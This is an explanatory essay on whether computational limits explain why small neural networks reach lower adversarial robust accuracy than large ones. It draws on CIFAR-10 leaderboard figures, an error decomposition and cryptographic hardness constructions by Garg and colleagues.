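# Do computational limits on training explain why small neural networks have lower robust accuracy than large ones?

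## The robust accuracy gap and what could cause it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layered functions with numerical parameters, also called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network labels a set of example images correctly. A trained network may label nearly all new photographs correctly and still fail when someone alters the pixels slightly. An alteration chosen to make the network err is called an adversarial perturbation, and people usually don't notice it.

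Training can make networks partly resistant to such perturbations. Large networks end up more resistant than small ones, but nobody has established why. There may be no setting of a small network's weights that resists them well, or good settings may exist that training does not find, perhaps because no fast algorithm could. The main rival explanations are too little training data and a poor training method. The cause matters because it determines whether better training could ever produce a robust classifier that runs on a device with little memory and computing power.

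### Measuring and training for robustness

Most of the measurements come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, with 50,000 used for training and 10,000 for testing. The standard threat model, which specifies what an attacker may do, lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. The allowed perturbations form the set $S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The attacker also knows the network and its weights.

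Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under the worst allowed perturbation, and robust error is the remainder:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its true label, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the classifier is wrong. An image counts as an error if even one perturbation succeeds.

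Nobody can try every perturbation of an image with 3,072 colour values, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the network. The basic attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts the image a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and after each step moves the image back into the allowed set if it has left. The loss is a numerical score of how wrong the output is. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, combines three attacks that use gradients with one that searches at random.

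Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, one entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once the evaluators added perturbations built against a different network. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that failed attacks had caused the contradictory claims about size and robustness. They tested networks in a range of sizes with AutoAttack and a tool that detects failed attacks, and the larger networks were still more robust. But their networks had only ordinary training, which usually leaves little robustness at this perturbation size. RobustBench's ordinarily trained reference network has 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

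Adversarial training is the most widely used remedy. It replaces the usual goal of low loss on the training images with low loss on the worst perturbed versions of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The attacker performs the inner maximisation, and the trainer performs the outer minimisation over the weights $\theta$. For each batch of images in a typical run, the algorithm attacks every image with ten PGD steps against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that this kind of training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

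### How large the gap is

A fair comparison holds everything fixed except the network. Three RobustBench entries from Gowal and colleagues' 2021 work on generated training data come close, since all of them used 100 million synthetic images. The smallest network, a PreActResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, reaches 58.50% robust accuracy. The largest, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million, reaches 66.10%. They differ by 7.6 percentage points in robust accuracy but by 1.4 points in ordinary accuracy. The robust gap is also larger in relative terms, since the larger network makes about 18% fewer robust errors than the smaller one and about 11% fewer ordinary errors.

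Later work has raised the whole range. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% with vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trained classifiers both to resist attack and to match the internal features of an image generator. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10, AutoAttack and a limit of 8/255.

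| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | about 11M | 100M | 87.35% | 58.50% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-28-10 | about 36M | 100M | 87.50% | 63.38% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 100M | 88.74% | 66.10% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-28-10 | about 36M | 20M | 92.44% | 67.31% | RobustBench |
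| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 50M | 93.25% | 70.69% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79M | 300M | 93.11% | 71.59% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366M | 300M | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| ViT-B/2 | about 90M | 50M | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |
| ViT-L/2 | about 300M | 50M | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |

Only the first three rows isolate the effect of size. Further down, a 79-million-parameter network has higher robust accuracy than a 267-million-parameter one. Wang and colleagues trained the larger network in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained the smaller one with the same amount of compute but on more images. Architecture also affects robust accuracy. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reached 63.7% with redesigned networks that had half the parameters of earlier designs. Larger networks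 therefore tend to have higher robust accuracy, but there are exceptions.

The leaderboard has almost nothing recent below ten million parameters. For that range the best guide is a formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the test losses of WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fitted values are $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. The size term then falls from about 0.158 at 6 million parameters to about 0.061 at 316 million. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy at roughly 0.75 points per 0.01 of loss, so this drop corresponds to about 7 points of robust accuracy. The real difference is probably larger when data are plentiful, because networks under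 100 million parameters did worse than the formula predicts when the training set was both large and of good quality. Bartoldson and colleagues left those networks out of the fit for that reason.

The size term describes how well one family of training methods does at each network size, so it doesn't measure what small networks can express. A better method might shrink the term.

### Splitting the error into three parts

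To say what "could cause" the gap means, it helps to break up the robust error of a single trained network. Take the class $H$ of all networks with a given small architecture, one for every setting of the weights, and name four robust errors:

- $R^*$, the error of the best possible classifier of any kind;
- $R(f_H)$, the error of the best network in $H$;
- $R(\hat f)$, the error, on new images, of the network in $H$ with the lowest robust training error;
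- $R(f_A)$, the error of the network that the training algorithm actually returns.

The excess of the last over the first is then a sum of three differences:

$$R(f_A) - R^* = \underbrace{R(f_H) - R^*}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_H)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{R(f_A) - R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The representation part is large when even the best weights give poor robust accuracy. The data part is large when there are too few training images to identify good weights, so a network can do well on those images and badly on new ones. The optimisation part is the error added when the algorithm returns a network other than $\hat f$. If several networks tie for the lowest robust training error, $\hat f$ must be one fixed choice among them, and that choice affects how the error is split between the data and optimisation parts.

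The optimisation part can be negative, unlike the first two. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss keeps improving. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, measured this in small ResNet-18 networks trained to imitate larger robust ones. With two of the larger networks as teachers, the small network's final robust accuracy was 5.4 and 7.0 points below its best value earlier in the same run. With two others, the drop was at most 0.2 points. Lee and Chung chose the best point in each run by its test accuracy, which slightly overstates the best value, and the final network does not exactly minimise robust training error. Still, the larger drops make it likely that an algorithm that stops early can return a better network than one that minimises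 the training error exactly.

The following numbers are invented. They describe three imaginary situations in which a small network ends up with the same robust error of 42%.

| Robust error, in % (invented) | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best small network | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Minimiser of robust training error | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Network that training returns | 42 | 42 | 42 |
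| *Representation part* | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| *Data part* | 12 | 10 | 33 |
| *Optimisation part* | 4 | 20 | −5 |

In Case A, the obvious fix is a larger architecture, since no small network gets its error below 26%. In Case B, a small network with 12% error exists, but the algorithm fails to find it. In Case C, the problem is a shortage of data, and early stopping has already recovered 5 points. The test error is 42% in all three cases, so an experimenter cannot distinguish them by the test result alone. Measuring the returned network's robust training error helps somewhat. If it is high, the network has failed to fit even its training images, so a shortage of data cannot be the only cause. But the experimenter still cannot tell whether better weights exist.

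The gap between a small and a large network is the sum of the differences in their three parts. $R^*$ cancels out, so the gap doesn't depend on its value, which is unknown for CIFAR-10 and may be well above zero. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled their best network. They judged that 727 of these no longer recognisably showed the labelled class, and estimated average human accuracy over all the perturbed test images at about 90%.

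### Three hypotheses, and what counts as a computational limit

The main explanations predate the current figures. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, asked why the methods of the time learned accurate classifiers but not robust ones. He set aside the possibility that no robust classifier exists, on the ground that people seem to classify images robustly, and listed three hypotheses:

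- (A) sample complexity: learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an ordinary one;
- (B) computational complexity: learning a robust classifier takes more computation;
- (C) classifier complexity: a robust classifier must itself be more complex, for instance by having more capacity.

His question compares robust with ordinary learning, but the hypotheses also apply to the gap between small and large networks. Hypothesis (A) corresponds to the data part of the error, (B) to the optimisation part and (C) to the representation part.

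Nakkiran added that the hypotheses can overlap. Suppose robust networks exist, but adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method for adjusting weights, fails to find them. The method may be too weak, which is (B), but the networks it reaches may also all be too simple to be robust, which resembles (C). The three-part split removes this ambiguity by defining $H$ to contain every setting of the weights, whether or not any algorithm reaches it, so Nakkiran's example counts as a failure of optimisation.

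A computational limit is only one of several possible causes of a large optimisation part. Under such a limit, a good small network exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no efficient algorithm finds it. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A training-method failure is a milder condition, in which the method in use misses a network that another efficient method would find. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like an example. Standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reached 51.70% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Training that started with a narrower network and added channels until it had the standard ResNet-18 architecture reached 56.52%. The procedure also included extra steps to stabilise the weights, so gradual growth may not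 account for the whole gain. Either way, standard training missed better weights in the same architecture, which another efficient method found.

A small compute budget can also cause the gap. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 and the roughly three times larger ViT-L/2 for 2,000 epochs each (an epoch is a fixed quota of training images) and measured robust accuracies of 71.31% and 72.17%. When they trained the smaller network for 6,000 epochs, it reached 72.52%. By their reported training speeds, this took slightly less time than the large network's 2,000 epochs, so this gap vanished at equal computing time. The large network also improved with longer training, reaching 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, but they report no equally long run of the small one.

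The formula fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues implies that more computation can make up for a moderate reduction in a network's size, but not for a very large one. They calculate that halving a network from the size that reaches a given loss with the least computation requires only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. But the formula includes a term that depends on the network's size and does not shrink with more training images. As a result, a network with less than about a twentieth of the optimal number of parameters could not reach that loss even with unlimited data. This conclusion extrapolates the formula far beyond the sizes it fits well, and the formula applies to only one way of training.

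Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) brought computational limits into the discussion of model size in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*. They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for certain constructed tasks every efficient learner needs a larger model than a computationally unlimited learner would. This differs from the plain form of hypothesis (B), because efficient learners do succeed on these tasks when given more parameters. They also wrote that, in practice, the failure of small networks to match the robust accuracy of larger ones "might be due to computational limitations of the learning algorithm".

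That sentence is an interpretation of the theorem, not part of it. It appears in a passage on limitations and open questions, where Garg and colleagues also say that their result does not cover all learning problems and that its relevance to real ones is unknown. The theorem concerns tasks built from cryptographic components, and its proof does not refer to photographs or gradient descent.

### What evidence could settle the question

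The competing claims differ in how an experiment could refute them. The claim that small networks have a representational limit means that no setting of their weights gives high robust accuracy. A single small network with high robust accuracy would refute it, whether that network was trained, cut out of a larger one or given weights by hand. Its robust accuracy must be measured reliably, since a network that withstands the available attacks may fail against a new one.

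If the limit is computational, a good small network exists but no efficient algorithm finds it. A single efficient algorithm that finds one would therefore rule out a computational limit. Training a large robust network and then compressing it into a small one can be such an algorithm, provided both stages are efficient. Success by that route would count against both the computational and the representational limit, whereas a network written by hand with inside knowledge of how the task was built would count only against the representational one.

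Failed training runs do not prove that no small network has high robust accuracy, or that finding one is computationally infeasible. Each run tries one algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, and visits a tiny fraction of the possible weights. We would expect a thousand failures if no such network existed, but also if one existed and this whole family of methods were unsuited to finding it. Failures are stronger evidence when the methods differ widely, but they are still circumstantial.

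The idea of a computational limit is also hard to apply to real images. Polynomial time describes how running time grows as problems get larger without bound, but CIFAR-10 is a single problem of fixed size. For CIFAR-10, the claim has to mean something looser, such as that no practical training procedure would find the small network. Proving either kind of limit also requires an exact mathematical description of the task, which exists for constructed tasks but not for photographs of horses and trucks. The proofs in this field therefore concern artificial problems, while the evidence about real images comes from what people have managed to train.

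## The computational explanation: efficient training may need a larger model

Researchers had linked poor robustness to limits on computation before anyone applied the idea to model size. In 2018 and 2019 they constructed classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but no efficient learner (an algorithm that takes labelled examples and returns a classifier) can find it. These tasks are too hard to explain why size helps, so Garg and colleagues had to construct a different task.

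### Tasks that defeat efficient learners at every size

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, first showed that learning a robust classifier need not require many examples. Suppose a list of $M$ candidate classifiers contains a robust one. A learner with unlimited time can try them all and keep the one with the lowest robust training error. The number of examples it needs grows only with $\log M$, so even an enormous list requires few examples, although trying every candidate can take exponentially long.

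Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem concerns learners that work in the statistical query model. Instead of seeing individual examples, such a learner chooses a function of an input and its label and receives the average of that function over the whole distribution, accurate to within a set tolerance. Bubeck and colleagues say that most known learning algorithms fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent.

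The inputs in their task are vectors of $d$ numbers that look like Gaussian noise, but the two classes follow different distributions within a hidden subspace of a few dimensions. These distributions lie on well-separated sets of values, so a classifier that knows the subspace can tolerate sizeable perturbations. Both distributions match Gaussian noise in their mean, variance and many further moments, so a query for an average reveals almost nothing unless it happens to fit the hidden subspace. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular subspaces to try. Ordinary classification is easy because one extra coordinate equals 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other, but an attacker who can move inputs by more than $\rho$ can make that coordinate useless. Robust learning then takes exponentially many queries, even if every answer is exponentially precise, whereas a learner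 with unlimited time can learn robustly from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

A learner outside the statistical query model might still succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) rules this out for polynomial-time learners, under a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. The generator in this paper also has a trapdoor, a pair of large prime numbers that lets anyone who knows them recognise its output quickly. The task is to distinguish that output from random strings, again with one extra coordinate that reveals the label until an attacker changes it. A classifier that contains the two primes is short and fast. But if the assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner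 does noticeably better than guessing under attack on every version of the task.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this construction. The trapdoor recognises only undamaged output. To tolerate $c$ changed bits in a string of length $n$, the classifier has to try about $n^c$ possible repairs, which is feasible only when $c$ stays constant as $n$ grows. They fixed this with an error-correcting code, a redundant way of writing a message that lets a decoder recover it after limited damage. Each input in their version encodes a random string $x$ together with one more bit. In one class the bit equals $F_k(x)$, where $F_k$ is a function that looks random to anyone without the key $k$, and in the other class it is the opposite. A classifier with the key tolerates changes to an eighth of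 the input bits. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. This is the weakest assumption on which cryptographers usually build. (They also proved a converse, that any task of this kind yields cryptographic tools.)

Over their two papers, Bubeck and colleagues had listed five possible situations, which Degwekar and colleagues called "worlds".

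| World | Robust classifier | Learning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None exists | Impossible |
| 2 | Exists, but takes too long to run | No usable classifier to learn |
| 3 | Exists and runs efficiently | Takes a large number of examples |
| 4 | Exists and runs efficiently | Few examples suffice, but no efficient learner succeeds |
| 5 | Exists and runs efficiently | An efficient learner succeeds with few examples, though perhaps nobody has discovered it |

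Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks in both World 2 and World 4. In World 2, no network of practical size can represent a robust classifier, because running one would take too long. The trapdoor and $F_k$ tasks belong to World 4.

World 4 can't explain why small networks have lower robust accuracy than large ones. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, calls hardness results of this type "representation-independent". They apply to every efficient learner, whatever efficiently computable classifier it returns, whether that classifier has a thousand parameters or a billion. On the trapdoor task, robust accuracy would stay at about 50% as model size increased, whereas on CIFAR-10 it rises.

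To explain why robust accuracy rises with model size, we need a task on which efficient learners succeed with large models but fail with small ones. Learning theorists already knew of a similar effect, in which a learner that must return a formula of a prescribed form may face a hard search that becomes easy if it can return a formula from a larger class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff, because the larger class can require more examples. Garg and colleagues turned the idea into a statement about model size. Their task belongs to World 5 because efficient robust learning is possible only with a large model.

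### A label that depends on a long hidden string

Garg and colleagues measure the size of a model in bits. A learner uses at most $p$ bits if it can return no more than $2^p$ different models. Their construction starts from a hidden string $P$ of $\alpha$ bits. (Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lengths, unrelated to the exponents in the formula for test loss.) Each input $x$ is a random string of the same length, and its label is the inner product

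$$y = \langle x, P\rangle = x_1P_1 + x_2P_2 + \dots + x_\alpha P_\alpha \pmod 2.$$

The label is 1 if $x$ and $P$ both have a one in an odd number of positions, and 0 if that number is even. For example, if $P = 1011$ and $x = 1101$, both strings have a one in two positions, the first and the last, so the label is 0.

Learning $P$ is easy. Each labelled example gives a linear equation in the unknown bits of $P$, and slightly more than $\alpha$ random examples usually determine all of those bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, then finds $P$ in polynomial time. The resulting model has $\alpha$ bits.

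A much shorter model does no better than guessing when $P$ is truly random. Without a model, the best guess at all of $P$ is right with probability $2^{-\alpha}$. A model of $\alpha/2$ bits can raise this probability by a factor of at most $2^{\alpha/2}$ on average, so a vast number of candidates for $P$ remain plausible. Any two candidates give different labels on exactly half of all inputs. With so many left, their predictions split almost evenly on nearly every input, which leaves no basis for choosing between 0 and 1.

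Storing most of $P$ is hardly better. A model that stores all but ten bits can determine the label only when $x$ has zeros in all ten missing positions, which happens for one in 1,024 inputs. It has to guess at random on the rest, so its accuracy is about 50.05%.

So far an efficient learner is at no disadvantage, because every learner needs about $\alpha$ bits. This changes when $P = f(s)$, where $f$ is a pseudorandom generator and the seed $s$ has only $\lambda$ bits. A learner with unlimited time can try every seed and store the one that fits the examples. The resulting model has $\lambda$ bits and runs efficiently because $f$ is efficient.

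An efficient learner cannot return such a short model. Suppose one could, and that its models of at most $\alpha/2$ bits predicted well whenever $P$ came from the generator. Then anyone could test whether a string came from the generator by using the string to label random inputs, running the learner on them and checking the resulting model's prediction for a new input. The prediction would be right about half the time for a truly random string, by the counting argument above, and more often for a string from the generator. This test would run in polynomial time, but by definition no polynomial-time test can distinguish the output of a pseudorandom generator from truly random strings.

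This argument applies to every efficient algorithm that produces a model from the examples, including one that trains a large model and then compresses it to $\alpha/2$ bits or fewer.

The efficient learner also needs more data than the unlimited learner, which needs a number of examples proportional to $\lambda$. The labels of $t$ examples carry at most $t$ bits of information about $P$, so by the same reasoning an efficient learner with fewer than about $\alpha/2$ examples must fail. An experimenter who saw the efficient learner fail on a small training set and succeed on a large one might blame a shortage of data, even though the small set already contained enough information to determine the answer.

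### Making robustness cost more

The next step is to make robust accuracy more expensive than ordinary accuracy. Garg and colleagues replaced $x$ with two pieces, a random message $m$ and a disguised copy of it:

$$x = \big(m,\; \mathrm{Enc}(m) + Q\big), \qquad y = \langle m, P\rangle.$$

$\mathrm{Enc}(m)$ is the message written in an error-correcting code, and $Q$ is a second hidden string, added as a mask. An ordinary classifier reads $m$ directly and needs only $P$. The encoded copy becomes useful once an attacker has damaged $m$.

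The construction uses the Reed–Solomon code, which treats the symbols of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at $n$ points. If the message has $k$ symbols, the rate of the code is $R = k/n$, and the decoder can correct up to $(1-R)n/2$ wrong symbols. The attacker may change the same number of symbols in the input. In the proof, the attacker replaces all of $m$ with random symbols, which takes $Rn$ changes, and uses the remaining $(1-3R)n/2$ changes to put random symbols at random places in the disguised copy. This remainder is positive only if the rate is below one third.

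A classifier that knows $Q$ subtracts it, decodes the damaged copy, recovers $m$ and computes the label from $P$. For a model with too little information about $Q$, the damaged copy is statistically almost the same as a random string, so with $m$ gone the model can only guess the label. The random damage matters because a clean codeword is redundant, and a model that knew the mask imperfectly might still detect the codeword's regularities.

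As with $P$, the last step is to generate $Q$ from a short seed. An unlimited learner stores the seed, but an efficient one has to store a large amount of information about $Q$ itself. It can easily collect this information because training examples are undamaged. The learner sees $m$, computes $\mathrm{Enc}(m)$, and subtracts it from the disguised copy to get $Q$.

This version has an unrealistic feature, which is that every input is about as long as the model. Real images are far smaller than the networks that classify them. Garg and colleagues removed the problem with a sampler, a fixed function that takes a short random string $u$ and selects a small set of positions in a long string. If a model leaves most of $P$ uncertain, then for nearly every $u$ the selected part is uncertain as well, in about the same proportion. The complete task, with $f_1(s)$ in place of $P$ and $f_2(s)$ in place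 of $Q$, is

$$x = \big([u_1],\,[u_2],\,m,\,\mathrm{Enc}(m) + f_2(s)|_{\mathrm{samp}_2(u_2)}\big), \qquad y = \big\langle m,\; f_1(s)|_{\mathrm{samp}_1(u_1)}\big\rangle.$$

The vertical bar means "restricted to the selected positions". The square brackets mark strings that have enough error correction of their own to survive any allowed attack. The input is now about $n \log\lambda$ bits long, while $f_1(s)$ and $f_2(s)$ have lengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which can be far larger.

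### What the theorems state, with an example

Garg and colleagues proved three theorems about this task, on the assumption that pseudorandom generators exist, which follows from the existence of one-way functions:

- Theorem 20: a learner with unlimited computation reaches any small robust error $\varepsilon$ with $2\lambda$ bits and on the order of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ examples. An efficient learner can do it with $\alpha+\beta$ bits and on the order of $(\alpha+\beta)/\varepsilon$ examples.
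- Theorem 21: an efficient learner whose models have at most $\alpha/2$ bits cannot bring even its ordinary error below one third.
- Theorem 22: for some constant $c$, an efficient learner whose models have at most $c\,\beta/\log\lambda$ bits cannot bring its robust error below one third.

The unlimited learner's bound is $2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$ because the proof lets it store a separate seed for each string. In the informal version of the result, the requirement for robustness is proportional to $\beta$, but the formal bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

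Suppose that the seed has 128 bits and $P$ has a million. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible seeds, and each labelled example eliminates roughly half of the remaining wrong ones. After 150 examples, the chance that any wrong seed survives is about one in four million, so the examples are almost certainly enough to determine the seed. But a machine that tested $10^{18}$ seeds per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. The efficient alternative is to collect about a million examples, solve the equations and store the million bits of $P$, which fit in 125 kilobytes.

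The table adds a mask $Q$ of ten million bits. The theorems describe what happens as $\lambda$ grows without bound, so the figures illustrate proportions but don't guarantee anything for this case.

| Learner and goal | Bound | Bits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, robust accuracy | $2\lambda$ are enough | 256 |
| Efficient, ordinary accuracy | $\alpha/2$ are too few | 500,000 |
| Efficient, robust accuracy | $c\,\beta/\log_2\lambda$ are too few | about 60,000 |
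| Efficient, robust accuracy | $\alpha+\beta$ are enough | 11,000,000 |

The third figure is surprisingly low because the proof requires a small $c$, at most about 0.044 if each code symbol has $\log_2\lambda$ bits. The robust bound in this example therefore exceeds the ordinary one only when $Q$ has more than about 80 million bits. The theorem allows $\beta$ to be any polynomial in $\lambda$, so Garg and colleagues can choose such a $Q$ and make the extra model size needed for robustness as large as they like. But the theorem does not predict how much extra size a given natural task requires.

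### When the attacker also has limited computation

The attacker in the proof of Theorem 22 only adds random symbols, which takes almost no computation and no knowledge of the model. The need for a large model therefore does not depend on an exceptionally powerful attacker. But in a second construction, Garg and colleagues showed that the attacker's power can matter a great deal.

This construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and no efficient algorithm can forge a valid signature without the private key. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, had already used signatures to protect a classifier. It attached a signature to each input, so that an efficient attacker could not alter the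 input and sign the altered version.

In the 2022 task, the label is a random bit $b$. Each input contains an encoding of $b$ with its signature, the public key needed to check the signature, and a second copy of $b$ masked with bits from a hidden string of length $\alpha$. An efficient attacker can damage the signed copy but cannot produce a valid signature for the opposite bit. The classifier lists every message whose encoding is close to what it received and keeps the one with a valid signature. It needs no training data or learned parameters because each input includes its own public key.

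An attacker with unlimited computation forges a signature for the opposite bit and replaces half of the encoded symbols with those of the forgery. The damaged copy is then equally close to the encodings of both bits, and both have valid signatures. Only the masked copy can show which bit is correct, and reading it requires knowing the hidden string. Garg and colleagues proved that no learner can succeed against this attacker with a model of $\alpha/2$ bits or fewer, however much computing time the learner has.

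Published robust accuracies measured with PGD or AutoAttack reflect only what efficient attackers can achieve, because both attacks are efficient algorithms. On the signature task, the classifier with no learned parameters would score nearly 100% against any attack anyone could run, even though every input has harmful perturbations.

On CIFAR-10, however, small networks do worse than large ones even against the efficient attacks that people run in practice. A construction that requires more parameters only against computationally unlimited attackers cannot explain this gap. Of the two constructions, only the one with the mask $Q$ has small models failing against efficient attacks.

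### Is the short model also a small network?

The comparison between 256 bits and 11 million bits leaves out a large part of both models. Garg and colleagues count only what the learner has to choose. They exclude the generator, the sampler and the decoder, which are the same in every model, however much computation these parts perform. An ordinary neural network has no comparable uncounted part, since training sets nearly all of its weights. The short model therefore supports the computational explanation of the robust accuracy gap only if it is also small as a network, which the bit counts do not show.

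The standard cipher AES can serve as the generator. It uses the 128-bit seed as its key and encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each encryption supplies another 128 bits of $P$. A public collection of logic circuits, *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE*, includes an AES circuit with 5,440 AND gates, 20,325 XOR gates and 1,927 inverters, a total of 27,692 gates for each 128-bit block. This circuit takes as input a key already expanded into the form that AES uses internally.

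In the simple version of the task, where every input involves all of $P$, the short model has to generate the whole million-bit string, which takes 7,813 blocks and about 216 million gates. A circuit that stores $P$ needs at most one AND and one XOR gate per bit, or two million gates. The circuit for the model with 128 learned bits is therefore about a hundred times larger than the circuit for the model with a million learned bits.

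The sampler changes the comparison. Suppose that each input uses 1,000 scattered positions of $P$. AES can compute any block without computing the earlier ones, so the short model needs at most 1,000 blocks, or about 28 million gates. A circuit that stores $P$ must be able to look up any position, and its size depends on how cleverly the designer arranges the lookup. But there is a limit to what any arrangement can hold. Describing one gate takes about 53 bits, to specify its type and its two inputs, so 28 million gates can encode at most about 1.5 billion bits. Once $P$ is longer than that, every circuit that stores it is larger than the circuit that generates it. (Both models also need the sampler, which this estimate leaves out.)

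The short model is therefore also a small circuit when the inputs are short and the hidden string is long enough. The theorem permits this because $\alpha$ may grow as any power of $\lambda$ while the computation needed for one position stays much smaller. With a 128-bit seed and a million-bit string, the short model need not be a small circuit.

Translating the circuit into a network raises the threshold. In his talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir built AES by hand from ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. His design uses two neurons for each XOR and 1,024 for each S-box, a table that replaces one 8-bit value with another. Encrypting one block with a 128-bit key involves 160 S-boxes, so the S-boxes alone take about 164,000 neurons. At ten weights per neuron, that is roughly 1.6 million weights, even if the network reuses the same weights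 for every block. A million-bit $P$ amounts to 62,500 weights of 16 bits each. If every weight counts towards model size, the network that generates $P$ could easily be larger than $P$ itself.

Real-valued inputs are less of an obstacle. The theorem is about strings of symbols, but an attacker can give a network fractions instead of zeros and ones. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the published paper from the same project, gives a method that makes a cipher network behave correctly and securely on such inputs. The method adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the size of the input and output.

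### Gradient descent on the constructed task

The efficient learner in Theorem 20 solves linear equations. Nobody trains image classifiers that way, and the difference matters more than it may seem.

Shamir says that every attempt to train a network to compute AES by gradient descent has failed. The networks memorised their training examples and could not handle new ones. He could write down suitable weights by hand, so an inability to represent AES did not cause the failure. However, this example doesn't reproduce the contrast between small and large models, because a larger network would only memorise more.

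The task of Garg and colleagues probably has the same problem. Its label is a parity, so it depends on whether a count is odd or even, and parities are a standard example of what statistical query learners cannot learn efficiently. Bubeck and colleagues noted that very few problems are exponentially hard for statistical queries but have a polynomial-time solution, and that all the known ones involve linear equations over finite fields. The inner product with $P$ is such a problem. If gradient descent behaves like a statistical query algorithm, as they assume, it should fail on this task whether the model is small or large. The benefit of size in the theorem would then apply only to learners that use algebra.

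This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best efficient learner, but it weakens the analogy with CIFAR-10, where gradient descent easily finds the larger robust networks. A closer analogue would be a task on which gradient descent succeeds with a large network but every efficient method fails with a small one.

### A sudden failure or a gradual decline

The constructed task also produces the wrong curve. Take the version with a sampler and 1,000 selected positions, and suppose that a model simply stores a share $q$ of the bits of $P$. It knows the label for certain when every selected position is either stored or multiplied by a zero in $m$. If the positions are spread at random, its ordinary accuracy is about

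$$\frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)^{1000}.$$

A model with 99.9% of the string's bits reaches 80% accuracy, and one with 99% reaches 50.3%, barely better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the PreActResNet-18 has about 4% as many parameters as the WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same synthetic data, but its robust accuracy is only 7.6 points lower.

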